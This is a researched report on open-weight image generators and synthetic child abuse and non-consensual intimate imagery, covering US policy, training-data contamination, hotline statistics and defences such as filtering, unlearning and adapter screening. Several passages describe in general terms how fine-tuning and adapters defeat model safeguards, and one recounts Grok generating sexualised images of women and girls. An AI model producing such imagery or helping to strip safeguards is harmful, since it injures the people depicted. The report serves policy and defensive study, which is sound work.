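# Open-weight image models, synthetic child abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery

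## What did the US government find about open image models in 2024?

Image generators are programs that produce new pictures from a written description or an existing picture. Some developers keep theirs on company servers, and others publish them for anyone to download. People have used the downloadable ones to make sexual images of children, and of real adults who did not consent. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, examined the problem in a 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency treated the abuse as a harm already happening but still advised against restricting the models, largely because of how the White House had defined the task.

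Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and many laws include wholly synthetic images in the category. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without that person's consent.

An image generator's output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, while users of a closed model can only send requests to its provider. A base model is the general-purpose model that a developer first releases. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes what it produces. An adapter, which many users call a "LoRA", is a small add-on file that specialises a base model and that people can share separately.

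### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model receives every request on its own machines, so it can refuse requests, record who asked for what, and suspend customers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it on their own computers or rented servers, where the developer by default sees no requests, has no accounts to suspend, and cannot enforce any filter it shipped with the model.

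Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights. Hosting sites can delete the files, but NTIA noted that people who already have copies can share them by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists this as one of five properties that distinguish open foundation models (foundation models are general-purpose models that others build on). The other four are wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to monitor use. These properties also account for much of the benefit of open models. For example, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company.

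Safeguards on closed models also fail. Users get forbidden output through clever prompting, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can weaken safeguards. NTIA acknowledged that one of the most publicised NCII incidents, in early 2024, involved a closed generator. But a closed provider that discovers such a failure can fix it for every user at once, which a publisher of open weights can't do.

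### The argument on abusive imagery

NTIA's roughly two-page discussion of CSAM and NCII begins with the work needed to make them. Before generative AI, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic and cartoon-like, and making a convincing fake nude of a particular person took considerable photo-editing skill and time. With an open model, someone else has already done the expensive training, so making abusive content "requires only a set of images" for fine-tuning. People depicted in NCII have often never shared a nude image.

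Applications built on open models, including "nudifying" apps that alter an ordinary photograph so that the person appears undressed, let users make images targeting specific people at "little to no cost". Because of this low cost, and because no provider limits how much a user can generate, producers can flood online platforms until moderators, and the police who receive the platforms' reports, can no longer keep up. NTIA concluded from the speed and volume of production that open models increase the risk compared with both closed models and older technology.

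The early steps of this argument are better supported than the later ones. For the claim that the legal system cannot handle the influx, NTIA cited a 2019 New York Times article by Keller and Dance, which reported that technology companies had flagged over 45 million abusive photos and videos in the previous year. The article is good evidence that investigators were already struggling, and so that more material would make their work harder, but it predates the current generators and cannot show how much of the material is now synthetic. NTIA gave no figure of its own and conceded that such risks are hard to estimate precisely.

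In the passage on CSAM and NCII, NTIA said fine-tuning matters because it lowers the barrier to making the images. It made a separate argument in its general account of model weights, that users can fine-tune a model's safeguards away, and returned to it when discussing discrimination, where the safeguards are those against biased output. The distinction matters in practice because tougher safeguards would help a lot if their removal were the whole problem, but they do less about a model that users can teach new subject matter.

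### The marginal-risk test

The comparison with closed models and older technology is based on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing tools already pose. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others. It is meant to stop analysts from blaming open models for dangers that would exist anyway. For example, an open language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little to what a reader of Wikipedia can already do.

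Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step test. The analyst first names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then establishes how much of that threat exists without open models, and then what defences exist against it. The fourth step is to present evidence of what open models add. The last two are to judge how hard the addition would be to defend against and to state the analysis's assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself show that open models made things worse.

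NCII was one of two cases they analysed themselves. The people responsible are typically individuals or loosely organised groups who target acquaintances and public figures. Before open models, people had long made such images with photo-editing software, and by 2020 a single automated service using earlier machine learning had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences also existed, mostly on the sites where such images spread, and included a non-profit that coordinates their removal. Open models made it possible to specialise a generator in one person and give the result to people with no expertise.

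They thought stopping the spread of base models was "generally not feasible", since some could already run on a phone or a laptop, but that a crackdown on models tailored for NCII was both feasible and warranted. They concluded that open models pose considerable marginal risk here and that plausible defences seem hard. In their other worked example, automated searching for software vulnerabilities, they found the current marginal risk low, partly because defenders can use the same tools.

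NTIA cited the paper to support its conclusion about both CSAM and NCII, but NTIA's endnote describes the cited discussion as being about NCII specifically. The paper's detailed analysis covers adults, so it supports the finding on CSAM less directly. The argument still applies fairly naturally to CSAM, since the loss of control and the ease of fine-tuning are the same.

### A threshold that missed the models

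President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had asked for a report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as models that have "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, weights) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health or safety. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and evasion of human control. NTIA took the size requirement to mean at least 10 billion parameters.

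NTIA found no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion parameters, so a rule restricting open weights from that size upwards would have covered none of the open image generators that existed when the report came out. The largest version of Stable Diffusion at the time had about 3 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the agency singled out as enabling the direct creation of CSAM, and whose training data turned out to include documented CSAM, has 860 million.

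The agency called the threshold a limitation of its report and explained that its chapter on social harms extrapolated from smaller models. It used CSAM and NCII as its example of a harm that a badly scoped restriction would fail to address. It also warned that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, because one 8-billion-parameter language model had outperformed a 70-billion-parameter predecessor on several tests. Lowering the threshold would not have fully solved the problem, since one low enough to cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 would also cover many small models that have nothing to do with images.

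Under NTIA's version of the marginal-risk test, a risk counted only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology (including AI models below the size threshold), and added by future releases rather than by weights already in circulation. Abusive imagery meets the first condition. It has difficulty meeting the other two if they are read strictly, because small models are already used to make it and their weights are already out. NTIA did not make this argument in its discussion of CSAM and NCII, but it does much to explain how the agency could find a present harm and still see no case for restricting the models its report covered.

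### Why the agency chose monitoring

NTIA, which had received 332 public comments, also based its recommendation on the benefits of open weights. It said they let universities and non-profits study models they could never afford to train, and let outsiders audit a developer's safety claims and test for bias. Small firms could build products without paying for access to a closed model, users could keep confidential data on their own machines, and artists could experiment cheaply. The agency also saw strategic value, since foreign developers who build on American models might adopt American norms. But it cautioned that weights alone are of limited use to a researcher without computing power or training data, and that they were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that train the most advanced models.

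The agency's arguments against restriction included the loss of that research and the chance that talent and investment would move abroad. Other countries could also keep publishing weights regardless of US policy. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. Based on the evidence available in mid-2024, the agency declined to say that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for the future. In its summary of risks and benefits, it asked how to weigh the spread of CSAM and NCII against everything else, but did not answer the question.

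NTIA proposed a cycle in which the government collects evidence, compares it with thresholds fixed in advance, and acts when a threshold is crossed. Officials would keep a portfolio of risks, each with its own indicators and possible responses. They would watch closed models in particular, because open models were expected to reach the same abilities later. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the web version of one chapter of NTIA's report, collects commenters' estimates of that delay, which mostly run from about six months to a year and a half. The agency left open the possibility of restricting weights where marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. In many cases, however, it expected downstream measures to work better, including improved moderation of illegal or abusive generated content.

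Monitoring was an odd fit for abusive imagery, because early warning is most useful before a harm arrives and this harm was already occurring. The report's appendix gives an example grid that matches indicators to possible actions, but the example concerns weapons. No comparable grid sets out how much CSAM or NCII would justify which response. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from foundation models, so even monitoring would have to wait for new staff and money.

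### After the order's revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the report. The report was only advisory. No later policy is known to have adopted its proposed portfolio of risks and thresholds, and the proposal seems to have lapsed without anyone formally rejecting it.

The new administration went further towards openness than its predecessor. An executive order in January 2025 led to a 28-page plan that July with a markedly different tone, Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. One section is devoted to encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. FedScoop quoted its central line: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The plan's goals are nonbinding,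 as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Congress addressed the images themselves in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

Federal vetting of AI models returned in 2026, after an executive order in June, but the framework is voluntary and concerns cybersecurity rather than image generation. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. NTIA had a similar trigger in mind, though this one is tied to hacking. As Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, the government had still not published the framework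 in mid-October, which left even its coverage uncertain.

As of December 2026, the US government encourages open weights, and its only review scheme reportedly leaves them out. Whether to restrict them is still debated. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observed that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, which strengthens an old concern about what a US-only rule could cover. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was pressing legislators to keep such models available, citing lower costs across industry.

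## Why can these models make such images, and how much do they account for?

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and one widely used collection, LAION-5B, turned out to include photographs of real child abuse. LAION-5B is a list of about five billion web addresses with captions, not a store of images, so developers have to download the pictures from the listed sites to train on them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of it, so it is an obvious place to look for the source of their ability to produce CSAM.

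### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the list for CSAM on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The main method was hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations share the hashes of images they have confirmed as CSAM, so a researcher can find copies without looking at them. Cryptographic hashes catch only exact copies, while perceptual hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also catch resized or compressed copies.

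Hash matching can't find images that nobody has catalogued, so Thiel looked for those with nearest-neighbour queries, which retrieve the pictures most similar to a given one, and machine-learning classifiers, which estimate what a picture shows. Outside parties then checked the candidates.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008, as 404 Media reported. The confirmed number is a lower bound. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the study covered a little over 32 million entries, less than 1% of the list, and the researchers called the result "a significant undercount". SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) inferred that thousands more probably remained. Also, nobody can check a picture that has left the web since LAION listed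 it. But Thiel did not pick the entries at random, so scaling the count up to five billion entries would not give a sound estimate.

LAION, the organisation behind the list, withdrew it and an older one, LAION-400M, in December 2023, and told 404 Media that it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. A cleaned version of LAION-5B came out in August 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The cleaning helps only models trained from then on, and people had already been downloading the weights of earlier models for two years.

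### Did those images give the models their ability?

It is doubtful that the models can make abuse images mainly because they were trained on them, since confirmed abuse images were a tiny share of the list. There were about 1,000 among five billion items, or 2 in 10 million. If the true number were a hundred times higher, the share would still be only 2 in 100,000. Developers also trained on only parts of the list, so some of these images may not have been used to train a given model. The small share doesn't rule out training on abuse images as the main cause, however, because some of the confirmed images appeared more than once, and a repeated image can affect a model more than its share of the data suggests.

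The rival explanation is concept combination, a model's ability to combine things that appeared only separately in its training data. A generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having been trained on such an image, because it has learned what astronauts look like and what riding looks like. A model trained on adult sexual images and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine those too. LAION-5B contained plenty of adult sexual images; *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as weakly curated web data with a substantial amount of sexual content. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research in which models could generate CSAM even after their developers had filtered the training data. We would expect this result from concept combination, though it could also occur if the filters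 missed some images.

Offenders can also fine-tune a base model to add what it lacks. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that people often train models on images of real victims, and that its analysts see new pictures of well-known victims as a result. Because this training happens after a model's release, it would have been possible even if LAION-5B had contained no abuse imagery.

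A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the confirmed images and once without, and compare what the two versions could produce. Running it would require possessing illegal images, so probably nobody will.

Including these images in the dataset wrongs the people in them, even if the images added nothing to the models' ability. Each developer who downloads the listed pictures makes new copies of a recorded crime. Survivors already live with the repeated sharing of images of their abuse. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files the organisation receives. Training a commercial product on such images is another use that the survivor never agreed to.

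### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have found and judged illegal under UK law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it identified in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore nearly tripled. *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026) specifies that the new figures cover still images only.

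IWF's own page for 2025 gives a slightly different number of images, 4,586. With 3,443 videos, that makes 8,029 illegal items recorded by the hotline that year. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, so the 40% rise in 2026 is measured against a low year. IWF's analysts suspect that some producers had moved from stills to video.

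YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) repeats IWF's figure of a 26,385% increase in AI-generated videos in 2025. IWF's hotline found 13 in 2024 and 3,443 the next year. The growth is real and alarming, but a percentage calculated from a base of 13 shows little more than that there were almost none before. IWF also warns that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that the release of several open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed".

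AI images were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF dealt with in 2025. Most abuse material is still photographs and recordings of real abuse, but the AI share is growing and the two are getting harder to tell apart. Analysts used to recognise synthetic images by an overly polished look, which many of the images no longer had by 2025.

Children's own reports give a smaller figure. In the first half of 2026, a UK removal service for under-18s received 420 reports of sexual images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these may involve ordinary photo editing, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

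### What the American reports count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline. US companies that become aware of suspected CSAM must by law report it there. NCMEC counts reports, and one report can contain many files or none. It recorded 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

The total number of AI-related reports for 2025 has changed so much that secondary sources disagree about it. In September 2025, NCMEC (2025) announced 440,419 for the first half of the year. The following March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave more than 1.5 million for the full year, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing investigators could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives more than 400,000 for the full year, which is lower than the earlier figure for the first half.

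Amazon's reports came from scanning billions of items from the public web before training its own models, not from people generating images. The company removed and reported anything that might be CSAM. After human reviewers went through the 1,098,047 reports, Amazon found that 99.6% were false positives and retracted all but 4,376. This almost certainly explains the drop in NCMEC's total. It probably also explains the odd half-year figure, since a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) attributes roughly 380,000 of those early reports to Amazon. The commentary predates the retraction and repeats a Bloomberg report that every one of Amazon's matches was known CSAM, a claim Amazon's review has since overturned.

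NCMEC divides the remaining 2025 reports as follows.

| Reports in 2025 | What they concern |
|---|---|
| More than 12,000 | CSAM that companies found in training data |
| More than 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM |
| More than 30,000 | Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a request |
| More than 145,000 | Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no typed request included |
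| More than 3,000 | Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat |
| More than 200,000 | A link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was |

Training data thus accounts for about 3% of the revised total. The earlier breakdown gave the same 12,000 after setting Amazon's reports aside, so that figure may not include the 4,376 that Amazon verified. The largest category is reports with too little detail. The version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* that still gave 1.5 million put this category at 133,000, and NCMEC has not explained the increase.

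NCMEC's annual report says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. This total combines the second, third and fourth rows of the table, and in four-fifths of the reports, people applied AI to an existing abuse file. Each of those cases is serious, since the file may show a real child, but the total does not represent 182,000 new synthetic images.

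On 16 November 2026 The Guardian and other outlets reported that AI-linked reports to NCMEC had risen by more than 8,400%, from 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated the figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that it counts tips rather than victims or images. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) links the rise to fake images of children, but the data support that link for only some of the reports. Childlight also warned that changes in reporting practice can look like a surge in AI-generated material. NCMEC's yearly totals stop at 2025, so no official figure yet shows whether the rise continued.

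NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, which is a better measure of the material itself. Companies flagged only about 11,000 in the same period, although the reporting form has had a box for doing so since October 2023. NCMEC also identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

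### Sexual images of real adults

No hotline keeps a comparable count of AI-made NCII, so researchers have measured the tools instead. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the public descriptions of downloadable models and found about 35,000 variants made to depict particular real people. These variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and the great majority depicted women.

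Many of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose, but people may use some variants for harmless fan art or satire, so 35,000 is not a count of tools for NCII. Ding and colleagues cite the study for "tens of thousands" of variants designed to produce NCII, which goes somewhat beyond what a count of models that depict real people can support. The number also does not measure how many images people made, because one variant can produce thousands of pictures or go unused.

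The targets now appear to include many more private individuals. In 2017 the best-known cases were face-swapped pornographic images of celebrities, and Kamachee and colleagues report that early misuse of Stable Diffusion also centred on famous people. Within months, new fine-tuning methods needed only a handful of photographs, which could come from a social media account or a school yearbook. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that online discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Hawkins and colleagues found model variants depicting people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

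The direction of the change is believable, because the tools became cheap and NCMEC sees classmates making such images of one another. Its size is much less certain. A count of threads measures talk about making images, not how many are made, and private victims often never learn that an image exists. Public figures remain targets. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found tens of thousands of such images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

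### How much comes from open models?

Kamachee and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to identify which open models people use for sexual video. In October 2025 they selected the ten families of open-weight video generators that had passed 10,000 monthly downloads on a large hosting platform. They searched forums and model-sharing sites for each family's name, once for sexual material and once for other material, and compared each family's share of the two. A few families accounted for most of the sexual videos and most of the model variants specialised for making them.

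Popularity explains part of this concentration. On one platform, a single model family produced 94% of the sexual videos in the sample, but also 91% of the other videos. The gap was much wider on the forums, where the same family's share of search results was about two and a half times as large in sexual communities as in general ones. The survey used all sexual content as a proxy for NCII, assuming that the same models are used for both. It also covered only open models, so it can show which of them dominate but not how much abusive imagery comes from open models as a whole.

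An older comparison, between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed service in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of specific people on a large scale, while modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. This supports the NTIA's view that open weights add to the risk. But OpenAI had also filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, so open weights were not the only difference between the two models.

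Keeping a model's weights private reduces abuse only if the provider uses the control this gives it. Ding and colleagues recount that in the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Grok is a closed model, so its developer, xAI, could have refused every one of those requests. Users needed no technical skill, and the images appeared directly in the replies to posts. Other closed chatbots have also produced pictures of real women stripped down to bikinis, on a smaller scale as far as anyone has reported.

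Nobody can calculate from these findings what percentage of the images come from open-weight models, because hotline counts rarely identify the model used. IWF publishes no breakdown by model. Its analysts, who see the material daily, report that open video generators became popular with offenders almost as soon as they came out in 2025, but this is an informed observation rather than a measurement. NCMEC's categories describe what a user did with AI, but not which system they used.

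The two organisations' figures also have different gaps. Companies submit more than 99% of CyberTipline reports, and a company can report an attempt to generate CSAM only if the attempt passes through its servers. If someone runs an open model at home, no company can report the images until they surface on a service that checks for them. The American figures therefore probably understate open models' role. Even a report that names a service may not show whether an open model was involved, since many nudification apps run on open models.

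## Can developers and hosting platforms prevent misuse once weights are public?

No known safeguard stops a determined person who has a model's weights and is willing to fine-tune it. Developers can still make misuse harder, mainly by acting before release, and hosting platforms can make abusive adapters harder to find. People disagree about how much these measures achieve while older, unprotected models are still in circulation.

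### Safeguards added to a finished model

The easiest safeguard to defeat is a separate filter that checks each picture before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with one in 2022. Because the filter is a different program from the generator, people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that it was no real barrier to misuse. Licence terms are also weak, since the developer can't see who breaks them. Some developers collect contact details before a download, but Mai, Heine and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) that this only records who obtained the model.

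In unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further until it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, while trying to preserve its other abilities. This changes the weights themselves, so users have no separate safeguard to remove. But most current methods don't reliably erase the concept, and unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring it back. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard, but this can be prohibitively expensive. Unlearning makes more sense on a service where users never get the weights. Civitai, a large platform for sharing image models, uses a form of it in its own online generator, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

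Tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful fine-tuning fail or take much longer. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abdalla and others that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, where a step is one small update to the weights. The protected model could still learn from harmless images. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected several hundred adult-content adapters from Civitai, and at least a quarter of those with a recorded training length were trained for more than 2,500 steps. Steps vary in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method would make misuse harder without ruling it out.

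Tamper-resistant training is also difficult to apply to child abuse imagery because it often requires examples of the material it is meant to block, which developers generally can't lawfully hold. Kale and colleagues would like a model that people could fine-tune on pictures of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both. They found that researchers had barely explored this.

### Filtering the training data

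Data filtering acts earlier, by keeping a category of images out of the training data. The best natural comparison is between versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on web data with little filtering, then filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each generation on one hosting platform. The last column below is calculated from their counts and ratios.

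| Version | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Version 2.x had 199 times fewer sexual variants than 1.x, but it also had about 81 times fewer non-sexual ones. People were therefore avoiding the model for all purposes, and the ratio of non-sexual to sexual variants rose only about 2.5-fold.

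The estimate of filtering's effect depends on why 2.x was unpopular. If the reasons had nothing to do with filtering, the effect was closer to 2.5-fold than to 199-fold. But filtering may have caused some of the unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote one forum user who said that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual images. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, weaknesses that may have had causes other than filtering. The true effect probably lies between the two figures, but a more precise estimate isn't possible from the counts alone.

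Sexual variants became common again with Stable Diffusion XL in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images, but the company neither confirms nor denies this in its technical report. All these counts cover sexual content in general, most of which may be lawful.

### The limit set by concept combination

Removing known abuse images from the training data may not be enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate images. In 2024 the child-safety non-profit Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that training sets containing adult sexual content exclude depictions of children. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow the recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

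Researchers can't lawfully use child abuse material to test whether a model can generate combinations missing from its training data, so they use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained small models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with other hair colours wearing glasses. The training data included no blonde people in glasses, but the models could still generate them. About 0.1% of the output showed this combination when the training set had 750 pictures of glasses, and about 1.5% did when it had 1,000.

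A jump like that suggests that imperfect filtering might work if it gets the number of images below the threshold. But those figures measure how often the combination appears when nobody is trying to produce it. In a second test, with black hair, the researchers steered the models towards the combination, and models trained with only 64 pictures of glasses produced it in about a tenth of images. Nobody knows how these numbers scale to models trained on billions of images.

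Creţu and colleagues tested the Thorn proposal more directly by removing children from the training data. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in pictures and used one of the most effective to filter two datasets. It caught about 94% of the child images in one and 87% in the other. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions and asked each for images of a child wearing glasses, with glasses standing in for sexual content.

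Filtering made the request only slightly harder to fulfil. Even with 94% of child images removed, 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies that more than a fifth of attempts succeeded, assuming they were independent and equally likely to succeed. The children looked older, at about 15 on average, compared with between 7 and 8 from the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning undid most of the protection. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years.

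Better detection of children in training data wouldn't solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an early Stable Diffusion model was trained, so the training data contained no images of it. They couldn't get the model to draw the character by describing it, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

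Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children offers "no protection to open-weight models", while Kamachee and colleagues regard filtering out sexual content as a key defence. The two groups disagree less than it seems, partly because they ask different questions. Creţu and colleagues ask whether someone who tries can succeed, and they would call an open model secure only if adapting it took about as much effort as training a new one. Kamachee and colleagues look at what people did when a filtered model was less convenient. The groups also studied different kinds of filtering, and nobody has run the glasses experiment with adult content filtered out instead of children. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that glasses are a crude stand-in.

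Separating the two categories has drawbacks whichever one the developer removes. A model without adult content loses lawful uses and, if Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a guide, many of its users. The filter for images of children discarded about 27% of all images in each dataset, because it also flagged many pictures with no child in them. One of the filtered models drew playgrounds less well, and both drew mothers as older. Filtering 34 million images took nine days on eight high-end chips, so two billion would take almost a year and a half on the same hardware. Large companies can afford that computing more easily than the small groups that also publish open models.

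### What developers disclose

Developers of open video models say very little about how they prevent misuse. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten popular model families in their survey. One report had a single sentence on filtering out sexual images, and another described testing for sexual content and CSAM. None mentioned unlearning or tamper resistance, and none described a staged release, in which the developer first offers a model as a closed service and watches for misuse before publishing the weights. Half of the licences prohibited NCII.

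None of the ten developers described testing its model under fine-tuning, which means trying to teach the model the unwanted content and measuring how much effort that takes. Such tests matter because modified versions account for so much of the misuse, and a model that refuses every request on release day may comply after a few hours of training. United States law rules out a direct test for CSAM, but not for adult sexual content. For CSAM, developers therefore use proxies or, as Kale and colleagues report, avoid testing altogether.

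Developers may have done more than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language documents. They wrote to all ten developers, and the only one that replied said it had filtered and tested its model but gave no details. The survey covered models popular in October 2025, so it can't show whether developers have reported more about their 2026 releases. Still, the lack of detail makes it hard to learn from experience. The report with the single sentence on filtering covers the model family that people used most for sexual video, and outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or whether fine-tuning overcame a good one.

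### What hosting platforms can do

Few people train their own adapters if they can download one, so hosting platforms have some influence even over models released years ago. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, the hosting platform Civitai banned models made to generate images of real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography.

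Users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face, a general platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. If the roughly 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted are close to the total, perhaps a seventh became public again this way, though nobody knows how many others users kept privately.

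Platforms mostly act after someone complains. Some block files that match a list of known abusive models, but the match has to be exact, so altered copies get through. Uploaders' descriptions are not a reliable alternative, because they can be false and often lack detail. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined 63,288 adapters on a large platform and found detailed training records for only about a fifth. Moderators can't check a suspect adapter by running it, because that might create a new abuse image.

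### Screening adapters without making images

Two methods published in 2026 try to identify abusive adapters without producing any images. Suriyakumar and colleagues load the adapter into its base model, feed in random noise, and record the model's internal activity, stopping before it produces an image. They average the results over many runs, and a classifier compares this average with those of adapters whose purpose is known. The idea is that training on abuse images changes how the model processes any input, even noise.

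Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters specialised for CSAM, and the method caught all of them for each of three base models (18, 34 and 74 adapters). *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release on WebWire, described this as "100 percent accuracy". That figure is the share of abusive adapters caught. It leaves out false alarms, which reached 4.21% of harmless adapters for one base model. The samples were also small. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, and catching 74 out of 74 with a rate of up to 4%. In the paper, the researchers warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use.

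False alarms matter because abusive adapters are probably a small minority of uploads. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are abusive. At the highest false-alarm rate, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. For the other two base models, the method flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adapters. Even in the worst case, moderators would have about 4,300 adapters to review instead of 100,000, but a platform couldn't safely delete files or report users based on a flag alone.

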